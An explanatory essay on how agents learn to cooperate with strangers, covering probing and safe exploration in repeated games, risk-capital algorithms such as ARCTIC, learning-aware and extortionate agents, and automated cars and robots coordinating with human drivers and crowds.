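Suppose such a program assigns a 20% chance to the other player using suspicious tit for tat and an 80% chance to it always defecting. If the program considers only the next round, it will defect, since the other player will defect either way and defecting yields 1 instead of 0. If it considers ten rounds, it will find that cooperating twice and then copying the other player yields 27 against suspicious tit for tat and 8 against constant defection. That averages 11.8, compared with 10 for always defecting. Over five rounds, the cooperative plan averages 4.8 and always defecting yields 5, so the program still defects. Over six rounds, the figures are 6.2 and 6, so it starts by cooperating.

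The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of rounds. Each round has four possible combinations of moves, so six rounds can go in 4,096 ways and ten rounds in more than a million. The program can also account only for the dangers that its models include. If none of the models resembles grim trigger, the program will treat a trial defection as harmless.

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, reviewed research on how machines predict one another's behaviour and listed safe exploration as an open problem. Carmel and Markovitch had recognised its importance almost twenty years earlier, but researchers had given it relatively little attention since. One difficulty is that a probe may change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In related fields, such as the design of experiments, researchers usually assume they know an experiment's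 possible outcomes and what they will lose by running it. Someone who probes a co-player may know neither in advance. Albrecht and Stone also mention that most methods for recognising another agent's plans assume an observer who doesn't interact with that agent, so these methods don't help in choosing a probe.

### Learners that stop too soon

A probe can also fail because the learner gives up before the co-player responds. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tested two general-purpose learning programs on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as above. One was Bayesian, meaning it assigned probabilities to models of its opponent and revised them after every round. It planned up to eight rounds ahead and soon learned to cooperate with tit for tat and with "two tit for tat", which opens with a defection and cooperates only after two cooperative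 moves in a row.

The Bayesian program never learned to cooperate with "three tit for tat", which requires three cooperative moves in a row. Making those moves loses 3 points in total, but each later round then brings 2 points more than mutual defection, so the program would have recovered its loss by round five. But it initially gave little weight to the possibility that three cooperative moves in a row would lead to cooperation. To find them worthwhile, it would have had to count the benefits over a much longer future, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Its models may have contributed to the failure, since they used only the previous round and could represent three tit for tat only roughly, as a player who starts cooperating again at random.

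In Poland and Hutter's version of the Stag Hunt, where mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1, the same program failed even against two tit for tat. It succeeded when it planned nine rounds ahead instead of eight. They attribute the failure to the relatively good payoff from defecting, which left the program with less to gain from trying anything else.

Their other program occasionally explored at random, less often as the game went on, and tried each strategy for increasingly long stretches. It learned to cooperate with three tit for tat and with even more demanding opponents. It learned far more slowly, though, and they gave it 20,000 rounds instead of 100. Two copies of this program usually ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they reached cooperation in almost half the runs of the Stag Hunt. Thorough exploration was enough to discover a fixed rule, but it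 was much less reliable when the other player was learning too.

### What theory can promise

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a more hopeful result in 1993. In their model of rational learning, each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, revises them as play proceeds, and always makes the best reply given those beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the other will really do, both eventually predict the course of play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium.

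That starting condition is hard to satisfy when two people have never met, because their beliefs must fit together. Loftin and Oliehoek explain that Alice's beliefs must allow for Bob's actual strategy, which depends on what he believes about her. His beliefs must in turn allow for her actual strategy, which depends on what she believes about him.

Even when the condition holds, the result does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect and expect each other to defect are already in equilibrium. Their predictions are accurate, but neither learns how the other would respond to an offer to cooperate, because neither makes one.

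Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether a better learning method could do well with any partner. They assumed a forgiving partner, meaning that if the learner sticks to one option for good, its earlier choices do not affect its long-run average payoff. In their game, learner and partner score 1 when they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. They prove that, even with only three options, no method can guarantee doing as well in the long run as always choosing the best single option would have done.

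The proof constructs a partner to defeat whatever method the learner uses. Take a game with ten options.

- Some methods eventually settle on one option. The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and from then on matches only the option that the learner was least likely to pick. The learner gets no more than about 0.2 per round on average, when it could have had 1.
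- Other methods never stop trying alternatives. The partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current option and starts matching it only after that. The learner keeps leaving too early and gets about 0.1 per round.

A method that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't can still fall short of the best option by at least 0.32 per round.

A learner is unlikely to meet such a partner by accident, because the partner must know the learner's method completely. For some methods, the partner may also have to do something that no computer can. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a method that a computer can run could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer can run. Their result rules out a universal guarantee, but it is weak evidence about ordinary partners.

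A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary partners. Suppose your partner always gives the best reply to whatever you have chosen most often so far, which is a simple and fairly sensible way to learn. If you have chosen the first option 100 times, you will have to choose the second more than 100 times before your partner follows. If you give up after 50 rounds, you will wrongly conclude that your partner will never change. The longer two people have been stuck in a bad habit, the longer one of them may have to try something else before discovering that the other would change too.

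Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only for a good reason, given what they believe about you. For example, a partner who expects you always to choose the first option has no reason to prepare a complicated rule for punishing you if you don't. Loftin and Oliehoek left it to later work to find learning methods with guarantees under this assumption.

### Learning without taking the risk yourself

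People often learn about one another without a risky test, by watching, asking around or looking at how the other party works. But somebody may still have to take the risk.

In the ten-round table, waiting works against tit for tat because the tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and risks getting 0. If both players wait, both defect in the first round, conclude that the other always defects, and never cooperate. Each ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they could have had by cooperating throughout.

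Reputation also depends on someone having taken the risk first. You can read other customers' reviews before you buy from a seller, but the earliest customers had to buy without them. Reviews still spare many people that risk, because one person's bad purchase can warn thousands of others. Roman and colleagues note that human cooperation often rests on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Albrecht and Stone list several surveys of research on trust and reputation among machines.

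A record is useful only if it covers the behaviour you need to predict. A seller may treat a regular customer well and cheat a tourist. And if everyone in a district has hunted hares for years, you can't learn who would join a stag hunt just by watching them.

Knowing what the other side wants can help where there is no record. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict how they would respond to something new. Suppose a hunter can see you setting off after the stag before deciding what to do. If you know that the hunter prefers 4 to 3, you can expect the hunter to join you, even if you have never tried it. This reasoning is less helpful in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector may have exactly the same payoffs and differ only in what they expect of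 you.

Inspection is the strongest substitute for a probe. Suspicious tit for tat takes only a few lines of code, and anyone who reads them can see that it will return cooperation. Testing a copy, which Wiblin sees as an advantage of machines, would show the same thing without harming relations with the original. But the program you examine has to be the one that will play, and you have to understand it well enough to predict what it will do. Reading and testing could both miss a hidden trigger of the kind Wiblin describes.

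People are harder to inspect but not completely opaque. Roman and colleagues cite work in which players behaved differently in social dilemmas when they could see each other's faces. They also mention a theory that people cooperate partly because others might detect an intended defection and punish it.

Two parties have few of these substitutes if they have no history of cooperation and neither will let the other inspect how it works. One of them will have to make an offer before knowing how the other will respond, though it can start with a small one, as a driver does by edging forward at a junction, or limit its losses beforehand.

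## How to keep the risk small

A risk is calculated if you know before acting how much you could lose and have decided that you can bear the loss. The usual baseline for measuring the loss is the guaranteed payoff, the highest average you can secure whatever your co-player does. You can secure 1 per round by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or by always hunting hares in the Stag Hunt.

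Game theorists call this the minimax value. Albrecht and Stone recount that the same idea dominated early research on games such as chess, in which programs chose their moves by assuming the opponent would play perfectly. But real players make mistakes, and researchers found that a program could do better by exploiting an opponent's known weaknesses.

An ε-safe strategy never has an expected payoff more than ε below what the agent can guarantee itself, where ε is the amount the agent is prepared to lose. Constant defection is 0-safe. Tit for tat is 1-safe in both games, however long they last. You lose 1 if the co-player defects in the first round. After that, the co-player can exploit you again only by cooperating first, and each time it cooperates, you earn at least 2 more than the guarantee.

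Losing 1 hardly matters over a hundred rounds with one partner, but it matters much more to a trader who deals briefly with hundreds of strangers, most of whom cheat. Such a trader needs a way to make offers that each risk losing less than 1.

### Risking only what you have won

Poker players face a similar choice. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A program can play a cautious strategy that guarantees it a certain payoff against any opponent, but it will win less from weak players than it could. If it changes its play to exploit their habits, a clever opponent may exploit the change. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a program can sometimes exploit opponents without risking its guaranteed payoff, which disproved their own earlier conjecture.

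*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a rule under which a player risks only what it has won in expectation. The player keeps a budget that starts at zero. In each round, it chooses the strategy that would do best against the predicted opponent without risking more than the budget. The budget then rises or falls by the difference between the round's expected payoff and the guaranteed payoff.

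The budget grows when the opponent makes a certain kind of mistake, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards and bets of £1, a player who matches a bet while holding the lowest card gives a gift, because they are certain to lose an extra pound. Winning because you drew the highest card adds nothing to the budget, since the calculation averages over luck. Some games contain no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if you choose at random, you break even on average however badly your opponent plays.

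Jeary and Turrini adapted the budget rule for programs that know only roughly what the cautious strategy is. They tested it in several variants of Kuhn poker, over 1,000 hands at a time. In one variant, the best result the program could guarantee was an average loss of 5.6p per hand. Against an opponent who played at random, the cautious strategy won 24p per hand and the budget rule won 58p. Another opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to the best possible reply for the other 900. Against this opponent, the cautious strategy lost 1.8p per hand and the budget rule gained 0.2p. A version that saved its budget for the final hands lost 2.9p, probably because the opponent had stopped making mistakes by then.

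Later work has extended the approach. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player can exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a method that measures how much a player could lose from each departure from cautious play if the opponent makes its best reply.

The rule also makes sense outside zero-sum games, where a gift need not be a mistake. If you defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other player cooperates, you get 4, which is 3 more than you could guarantee. You can then risk that extra 3 by cooperating for a while. This is the "wait and see" strategy from the previous section, and it fails in the same way when both players use it.

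### Risk capital in a social dilemma

Cooperation can start only if some agent is willing to risk losing some payoff. Roman and colleagues call the amount an agent is willing to lose in trying to cooperate its risk capital. An agent that insists on complete safety can't make the first offer, because even a 10% chance of cooperating lets a hostile co-player hold it to an average payoff of 0.9 in that round. But they argue that giving up a small amount of safety is enough to achieve nearly full cooperation in the long run.

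The method combines two beliefs about the co-player. The hostile belief is that the co-player will do whatever harms you most, which in both games means defecting in every round. The cooperative belief is that the co-player will cooperate more in future if you cooperate often enough now, and less if you don't. You split the weight between the two beliefs and choose the best reply to the mixture.

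Cooperation can be worthwhile even if you give the cooperative belief a small weight. In its simplest form, the belief is that cooperating now makes the co-player cooperate in all nine remaining rounds and defecting now makes them defect in all nine. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 in this round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the belief is right, it also raises your payoff by 3 in each later round, or 27 in total. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if you give the belief a weight above 1 in 27, or about 3.7%.

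The weight also limits how much you can lose by being wrong. Roman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most the weight times the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. Over ten rounds that gap is 40 points, so a weight of 1 in 27 limits the loss to about 1.5. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a similar result for zero-sum games, where planning for an opponent who may or may not follow your prediction amounts to choosing the best reply among ε-safe strategies. Damer and Gini's method, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, also covers games that are not zero-sum and lets the player set confidence in the prediction and the tolerable loss separately.

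Too much suspicion can also stop you from benefiting from a friendly partner. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) describes a machine with two levers that hides a prize behind one of them in each round. A friendly machine tends to put the prize where it expects you to look, and a hostile one tends to put it elsewhere. With the paper's settings, a predictable player would win about 72% of the time from the friendly machine and 28% from the hostile one. If you choose by tossing a coin, you win half the time from either, which protects you from the hostile machine but prevents the friendly one from helping you.

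Roman and colleagues named their algorithm ARCTIC, after the title of their paper. It repeats a short procedure.

1. It starts with no risk capital and gives all its weight to the hostile belief.
2. In each round, it gives the cooperative belief a weight equal to its current capital and makes the best reply to the mixture.
3. It then adds the round's expected payoff to its capital and subtracts the guaranteed payoff. Capital can't exceed 1, at which point the algorithm acts entirely on the cooperative belief.

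If a trusted co-player defects, capital falls, and the algorithm becomes more likely to defect in the next round. But if it has plenty of capital, it may keep cooperating after a single defection. This makes it less prone than tit for tat to long runs of retaliation after an accidental defection.

### A simplified run

A simpler rule shows how the capital grows. A player starts with risk capital *k*, measured in points, and cooperates with probability *k* in each round. Cooperating against a defector loses 1 point, so if the opponent defects, the player's expected loss in that round is *k*. This uses up the capital, and the player defects for the rest of the game.

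If the co-player matches your probability of cooperating, you lose *k* on average through your own cooperation and gain 3*k* through theirs. This leaves you 2*k* better off than the guarantee and triples your capital.

| Round | Capital at the start | Chance that you cooperate | Expected gain over the guaranteed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04 | 4% | 0.08 |
| **2** | 0.12 | 12% | 0.24 |
| **3** | 0.36 | 36% | 0.72 |
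| **4** | 1.08 | 100% | 2 |

You both cooperate fully from round four. Over ten rounds you expect about 25 points, compared with 30 for two players who cooperate from the start. Against a constant defector you expect 9.96, compared with 9 for tit for tat. You give up about 5 points with a good partner to gain 0.96 with a bad one, which is worthwhile only if bad partners are more than about five times as common as good ones.

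You lose the 5 points during the slow start, so the loss is still 5 after a hundred rounds, when full cooperation would have yielded 300. Roman and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which the loss from caution stops growing after a certain point. Starting with much less capital doesn't delay cooperation by much. With 0.001 instead of 0.04, you would reach full cooperation in round eight.

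In the Stag Hunt, capital grows more slowly at first, because a small chance that both hunters go after the stag is worth little. The capital starts at 0.04 and roughly doubles each round, and full cooperation begins in round five.

The run depends on some generous assumptions. The co-player must be able to see your intentions, because someone who sees only your moves will usually see a defection in round one. If players occasionally make mistakes, a 4% chance of cooperating may look like a mistake. The co-player must also respond in the same round. If they instead copy your probability from the previous round, you have to wait for them to return each offer before making another, and you don't settle into full cooperation until round nine.

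You also need to know your guaranteed payoff, and there must be future rounds in which to use what you gain.

### How ARCTIC performed

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC over 100 rounds of each game, with random errors in 5% of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it soon cooperated with tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and so gives ARCTIC something to invest. It cooperated very little with a player that always defected. Two copies of ARCTIC built up trust much more slowly. Both started with nothing to invest, so the first cooperative moves presumably came from random errors.

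They then trained neural networks to play the games. They gave a network the cooperative belief by training it with co-players who gained from its success whenever it had been cooperative enough. The table shows average scores over 100 rounds, converted to the payoffs used here. Mutual defection gives 100 in either game, while mutual cooperation gives 300 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 400 in the Stag Hunt.

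| | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a copy of itself | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a defector | Stag Hunt, against a copy of itself | Stag Hunt, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 100 | 100 | 398 | 1 |
| **Cooperative belief only** | 221 | 40 | 395 | 1 |
| **ARCTIC, no starting capital** | 136 | 99 | 108 | 99 |
| **ARCTIC, starting capital of 1** | 181 | 99 | 293 | 98 |

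Starting with some capital was worthwhile. In the Stag Hunt, it raised ARCTIC's score against a copy of itself by 185 points and lowered its score against a defector by only 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain was 45 points and the loss was less than 1.

However, complete caution gave up most of the benefit of cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, ordinary learners cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while two copies of ARCTIC with no starting capital barely did better than constant defectors. ARCTIC is therefore most useful when defectors are common enough to justify the protection. Even its best score in the Prisoner's Dilemma was well below 300. The evidence also comes from only two very small games, with three training runs per agent. Roman and colleagues say that larger settings would make both the guaranteed payoff and cooperation harder to identify.

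### Small stakes and stated intentions

People often make small offers but rarely cooperate with a probability of 4%. You could send the stranger a parcel with 4% of the goods, then 12% and then 36%, as long as they keep matching you. The average payoffs are the same as in the simplified run, but the stranger can see exactly what you are offering without guessing your intentions. You also know the most you can lose, whereas a 4% chance of sending everything means that about one trader in 25 loses a full parcel straight away.

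Raising the stakes works only if the task can be divided into parts that are useful on their own. Two hunters who each spend 4% of their day hunting the stag will probably catch nothing, and half a bridge is useless to the two towns that want one.

A partner's behaviour in small exchanges may also be a poor guide to their behaviour in large ones. Suppose a cheat cooperates with you for nine rounds, and round ten is worth twenty times as much as the others. By then you have about 13 points of capital, and sending everything would put 20 at risk. Under the rule of risking only your winnings, you would send about 65% of the goods. The cheat can still send an empty box, but you would then end up roughly where you would have been if you had never cooperated, with your guaranteed payoff intact.

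Talking can shorten the early rounds. If you tell a suspicious stranger that you will send goods now and keep doing so as long as they do, they may send theirs at once, but a cheat could make the same promise. A sensible compromise is to consider promises when choosing which arrangement to try, but base the amount you risk on past behaviour. After several rounds, you can check whether the co-player kept their promises, and a record of kept promises is better evidence than any single statement.

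### Allowing for what the co-player learns

The methods so far limit what you lose while you learn about a co-player. But your co-player may also be learning about you, and your choices affect what they learn. If you reward their cooperation now, they may cooperate more later.

An ordinary learning program ignores this effect. It shifts towards whichever actions earned more and treats the other player as part of its environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such programs often learn to defect.

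Learning-aware agents take into account how their behaviour affects what a co-player learns. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early example, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). LOLA calculates how a slight change in its own behaviour would alter the co-player's next adjustment, and uses the result in its decision. According to Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, such methods have to assume a particular learning rule for the co-player. The assumption is also inconsistent when two such agents meet, because each treats the other as a simpler learner than it is.

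Other methods avoid that calculation by planning over a period long enough for the co-player to adjust several times. They need one group of agents that learns quickly and another that learns slowly. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues used extortion as the starting point for explaining why such agents come to cooperate.

Suppose your co-player sends goods 60% of the time after rounds when you sent yours, and never after rounds when you didn't. If you always send, you average 1.8 per round and the co-player averages 3.4. If you never send, you both average 1. You do better the more often you send, so if you only adjust towards higher payoffs, you will end up sending every time while the co-player takes most of the gains.

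A learning-aware agent learns to profit from simple learners in this way. When two such agents meet, each makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more, and as both adjust, they move towards full cooperation. In Meulemans's account, agents need to meet both kinds of co-player, because they learn to extort instead of just defecting by playing simple learners, and move from extortion to cooperation by playing other learning-aware agents.

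Weis, Meulemans and colleagues found a simpler way to get the same result. They used sequence models, which, like language models, predict what comes next from everything so far. Each agent played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed rule, such as one that usually cooperates after mutual cooperation. Nobody told the agents whom they were playing, so they had to infer it from the moves.

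The agents learned to cooperate under two training methods. They defected when Weis and colleagues told them what kind of co-player they faced, or trained them only against other learners. Cooperation therefore seems to have required the agents to work out for themselves who they were playing.

Further experiments support the explanation based on extortion:

- Agents trained only against fixed rules learned to identify an unfamiliar rule and find the best reply to it within a single game.
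- A new agent, trained against one of these adaptable agents, learned to extort it.
- Two agents that had learned extortion became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

This is good evidence about how cooperation arose in that setting, but the main results come from small networks playing one game, and they don't guarantee safety. An agent that adapts quickly to others is useful to a fair partner, but an extortionist can easily exploit it, and the second experiment shows that a co-player can learn to do this.

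Cooperation between learners can also depend on details unrelated to their goals. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulates populations of agents that react to the co-player's last move. The populations reliably pass through a stage in which agents almost never forgive a defection. Agents that all learn at the same low rate then move on to a generous form of tit for tat, which sometimes forgives. If their learning rates vary, the same population ends in constant defection.

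### Patient exploiters and lasting losses

An ε-safe strategy doesn't protect against extortion, because the player who gets 1.8 from an extortionist is still well above the guaranteed 1. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an extortionist could get ARCTIC to accept less than a fair share, because ARCTIC is designed to resist co-players who want to harm it, and an extortionist only wants more for itself.

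You could refuse to cooperate on those terms. You would lose 0.8 per round, but the extortionist would lose 2.4, which gives them a reason to offer something better if they are still learning. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, built an algorithm on this principle. It adapts to several kinds of co-player, but when it detects evidence of exploitation, it switches to a strategy that enforces a fair share. This is meant to remove the co-player's incentive to exploit it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as fair, and two algorithms with different standards could punish each other.

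Some losses can't be made up later. A learner that defects once against a partner playing grim trigger loses that partner's cooperation for good, however much payoff it has saved up. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest judging a learner more leniently in such cases, by comparing its results with what the best strategy could still have guaranteed after the worst possible start. This is fairer to a learner that couldn't have known about the danger, but it doesn't restore the partner's cooperation.

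Averages can also hide the danger of ruin. Suppose a trader will go bankrupt if a single full parcel goes unreturned, but would otherwise be sure of 1 point in each of ten rounds. A trader who cooperates with a cheat in round one then loses all 10 points instead of 1, so a 4% chance of sending a full parcel carries an expected loss of 0.4 instead of 0.04. By sending 4% of the goods, the trader would still lose only 0.04 and would stay in business. A driver pulling out in front of another car can't limit the loss this way, because a full-speed collision is just as bad however unlikely it seemed.

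## Traffic: coordinating with drivers who follow different norms

Two drivers approach each other on a road partly blocked by a broken-down lorry. They can pass safely if both slow down. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene as an everyday example of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used so far, each driver gets 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, that driver has to brake hard and gets 0, while the other gets through sooner and gets 4. If both push on, both have to stop and sort it out, and each gets 1.

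The payoff of 1 assumes that both drivers manage to stop. Suppose instead that they crash and each loses 100. A driver now does best to slow down if the other pushes on, since 0 is better than −100, but still does best to push on if the other slows down. Game theorists call this game Chicken. Both drivers want to avoid the crash, but each wants to go first. Pushing on is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver will slow down exceeds 100 in 101, or about 99%.

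Drivers act with that much confidence many times a day, because they share rules and habits about who goes first.

### Written rules and local norms

Traffic law settles many of these cases, but local norms fill its gaps and sometimes contradict it. Under German law, drivers in a closing lane should continue to the end and take turns merging. Drivers elsewhere may see this as jumping the queue. In Pittsburgh, when the light turns green, oncoming drivers often let a car turn left in front of them even though they legally have priority. Honking is often a routine warning in India but more often a complaint in Britain. Pedestrians in Japan usually wait for the green signal even on a quiet street, while many Londoners cross without waiting.

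American law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, but many only slow down, a habit known as the California stop. A car that always stops completely obeys the law but may surprise the driver behind it.

Drivers pick up their habits partly by copying each other. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 review, describes a design by Landolfi and Dragan in which an automated car decides which nearby vehicles to follow, in what respect and when, and then copies their behaviour. This helps where everyone does the same thing, but is less useful at a junction where the car must deal with one particular driver.

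### Cars that wait too long

A car that avoids coordinating with other drivers by waiting until it is certain that the way is clear may get stuck, as robots have among pedestrians. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning program classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

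Part of the cause is uncertainty. A program that predicts each pedestrian separately has to allow for the many places that person could be in a few seconds. With enough pedestrians, those places cover the whole floor. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, when its program doesn't model how people and robots cooperate. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor. If the program predicts that both will carry straight on, it finds no gap, even though they would probably move apart if the robot kept coming.

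In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a remedy in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their program considers the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with where each person is likely to go, treats any combination of paths as unlikely if it would bring two people, or a person and the robot, too close together, and picks the most probable combination. The robot takes the next step of its path in that combination, and the program plans again.

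The robot had to cross six metres of crowded floor. It wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. The team completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted these runs as unsafe.

| | Unsafe runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts each person separately** | 63% of 126 | Often crept along the walls |
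| **Basic cooperative model** | 28% of 89 | Moved into the crowd, and people made room |
| **Cooperative model that also predicts destinations** | 19% of 108 | About as fast as a human operator at most densities |
| **Stops whenever a collision is possible** | None | Made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre |
| **Human operator with a remote control** | None of 85 | Did better than every program |

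The assumption that people would cooperate reduced unsafe runs far more than predicting their destinations did. The program that predicted each person separately planned as if nobody would react to the robot, so it kept the robot at the edges of the room, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. The fourth program was perfectly safe but useless in a dense crowd. Trautman and colleagues add that people find a stationary robot hard to interpret, since it might be waiting for them or switched off.

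These robots moved at walking pace or less, and a bump in a cafeteria rarely injures anyone. On a road, stopping can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 took a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had not cleared the car for motorways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went round it. A fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

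### Edging forward to find out

Human drivers often resolve uncertainty by moving a little and watching what happens. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a car that does this deliberately to find out whether another driver is attentive or distracted. Its movements are probes of the kind described earlier.

The program starts with a probability for each type of driver and a model of what each type wants. In this model, a distracted driver cares less about avoiding collisions. The program then repeats four steps.

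1. For each manoeuvre it could make over the next few moments, it predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond.
2. It rates the manoeuvre by how much the response should reduce its uncertainty about the driver, plus a term for the car's ordinary aims, such as avoiding a crash.
3. It makes the first part of the best manoeuvre.
4. It watches the driver's response, revises the probabilities and plans again.

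Entropy measures uncertainty. For two types of driver with probabilities *b* and 1 − *b*, it equals −*b* log *b* − (1 − *b*) log(1 − *b*). With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 1 bit when the two types are equally likely and 0 when the type is certain. If the types are equally likely and both would drive on while the car waits, the entropy stays at 1 bit.

Sadigh and colleagues' car probed other drivers in three ways that the researchers had not programmed: it edged into another driver's lane, braked slightly in front of a driver behind, and inched forward at a junction. A car that optimised only for avoiding collisions stayed in its lane or waited at the junction, and sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse.

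They then tested the program with eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and encountered both the probing car and the passive one. Averaged over both cars, the program estimated a 66% probability that a driver was attentive when they were, and 34% when they were distracted. The estimates were more accurate with the probing car for both kinds of driver. When the probing car detected a distracted driver, it retreated by returning to its lane, braking less or backing away from the junction.

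Eight young people in a simulator are a small basis for conclusions about drivers in general. The program also assumed that a driver's type never changes, although Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car nudges at them. Sadigh and colleagues hadn't tested whether people would accept such probes. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, a simulation study from 2023, found that a car could do better overall by probing drivers and using what it learned than by learning passively, but it also assumed that drivers don't change.

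### The same response in another town

Suppose a car edges forward at a junction and the approaching driver yields. In this town, attentive drivers yield 80% of the time and other drivers yield 20% of the time, and the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive. In 100 such encounters, 40 of the 50 attentive drivers would yield, as would 10 of the 50 others. So 40 of the 50 drivers who yield are attentive, and the probability that this driver is attentive rises from 50% to 80%. In the measure above, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits.

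Suppose the car moves to a town where drivers on the main road hold their speed and expect anyone edging out to wait. Attentive drivers there yield only 30% of the time. In a third town, attentive drivers speed up to close the gap and yield 10% of the time. Distracted drivers yield 20% of the time in all three towns, because they sometimes slow down while looking at a phone.

| | Attentive drivers who yield | Others who yield | Chance of being attentive after a yield | Chance of being attentive after no yield |
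|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First town** | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| **Second town** | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| **Third town** | 10% | 20% | 33% | 53% |

Yielding is good evidence of attention in the first town, weak evidence in the second and evidence of distraction in the third. A car that kept the first town's figures would misjudge many drivers in the other two with high confidence. More probing would not correct the error, because the car would misread each new response in the same way until it learned how attentive drivers behave locally.

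Even in the first town, knowing a driver's type is not enough to justify pulling out. A driver who has yielded once has only a 68% chance of yielding on another occasion, and even a driver known to be attentive yields only 80% of the time. Both figures are far below the 99% required when a crash counts as a loss of 100. The car therefore has to detect the other driver slowing down before it goes.

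### Selfishness or custom

Other researchers estimate how much a driver cares about other people. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses this as an angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the formula, in which *φ* is the angle:

total value = cos *φ* × own payoff + sin *φ* × other's payoff

At 0°, a driver cares only about their own payoff. At 45°, they care equally about their own payoff and the other person's, and at 90°, they care only about the other person's.

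In the narrow-road game without a crash, slowing down lowers a driver's payoff by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3, whatever the other does. A driver will therefore slow down if 3 sin *φ* is greater than cos *φ*, which means an angle above about 18°. If slowing down raised the other driver's payoff by only 1, the threshold would be 45°. Someone who gives way in the first case but not in the second probably has an angle between 18° and 45°, so a car that observes a driver for long enough can narrow its estimate of the angle.

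In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues put this measure into a game-theoretic controller for an automated car. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), they used it both to control the car and to estimate what human drivers intended. A car could use such estimates to identify which drivers are likely to let it merge. Game-theoretic controllers need long calculations to find the equilibrium, which is a problem when a gap in traffic lasts a few seconds.

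The estimate also depends on the local norm. A driver in the second town who holds their speed may be as considerate as one in the first town who yields, because everyone in the second town expects the car at the junction to wait. An observer who doesn't know this will conclude that the second town's drivers are selfish. Comparing each driver with others in the same place partly corrects this error, because only unusual behaviour then counts as evidence of character.

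### Learning a convention from a few observations

A newcomer may need little evidence to learn a local convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten simulated drivers together on a grid. Each driver could see only what was nearby, and earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 separate training runs, the drivers learned to keep to the left in some runs and to the right in others.

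Drivers who did well with their training partners did worse among drivers from a training run that used the other convention. More training in the original group would not have helped, because both conventions worked equally well there.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave a new learner 20 observations of the group it was about to join, two for each driver, each recording a situation and what the driver did in it. They trained the learner with simulated partners as before, but added a reward for acting as the observed drivers had. It usually learned the group's convention and scored nearly as well as if it had trained with the group all along. A learner that only imitated the 20 observations drove badly, because they covered very few of the situations it met.

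A few observations are enough because most ways of driving are not stable conventions. If you assume that everyone already follows a workable convention, you only have to find out which one, and seeing a few cars on the left side of the road rules out driving on the right.

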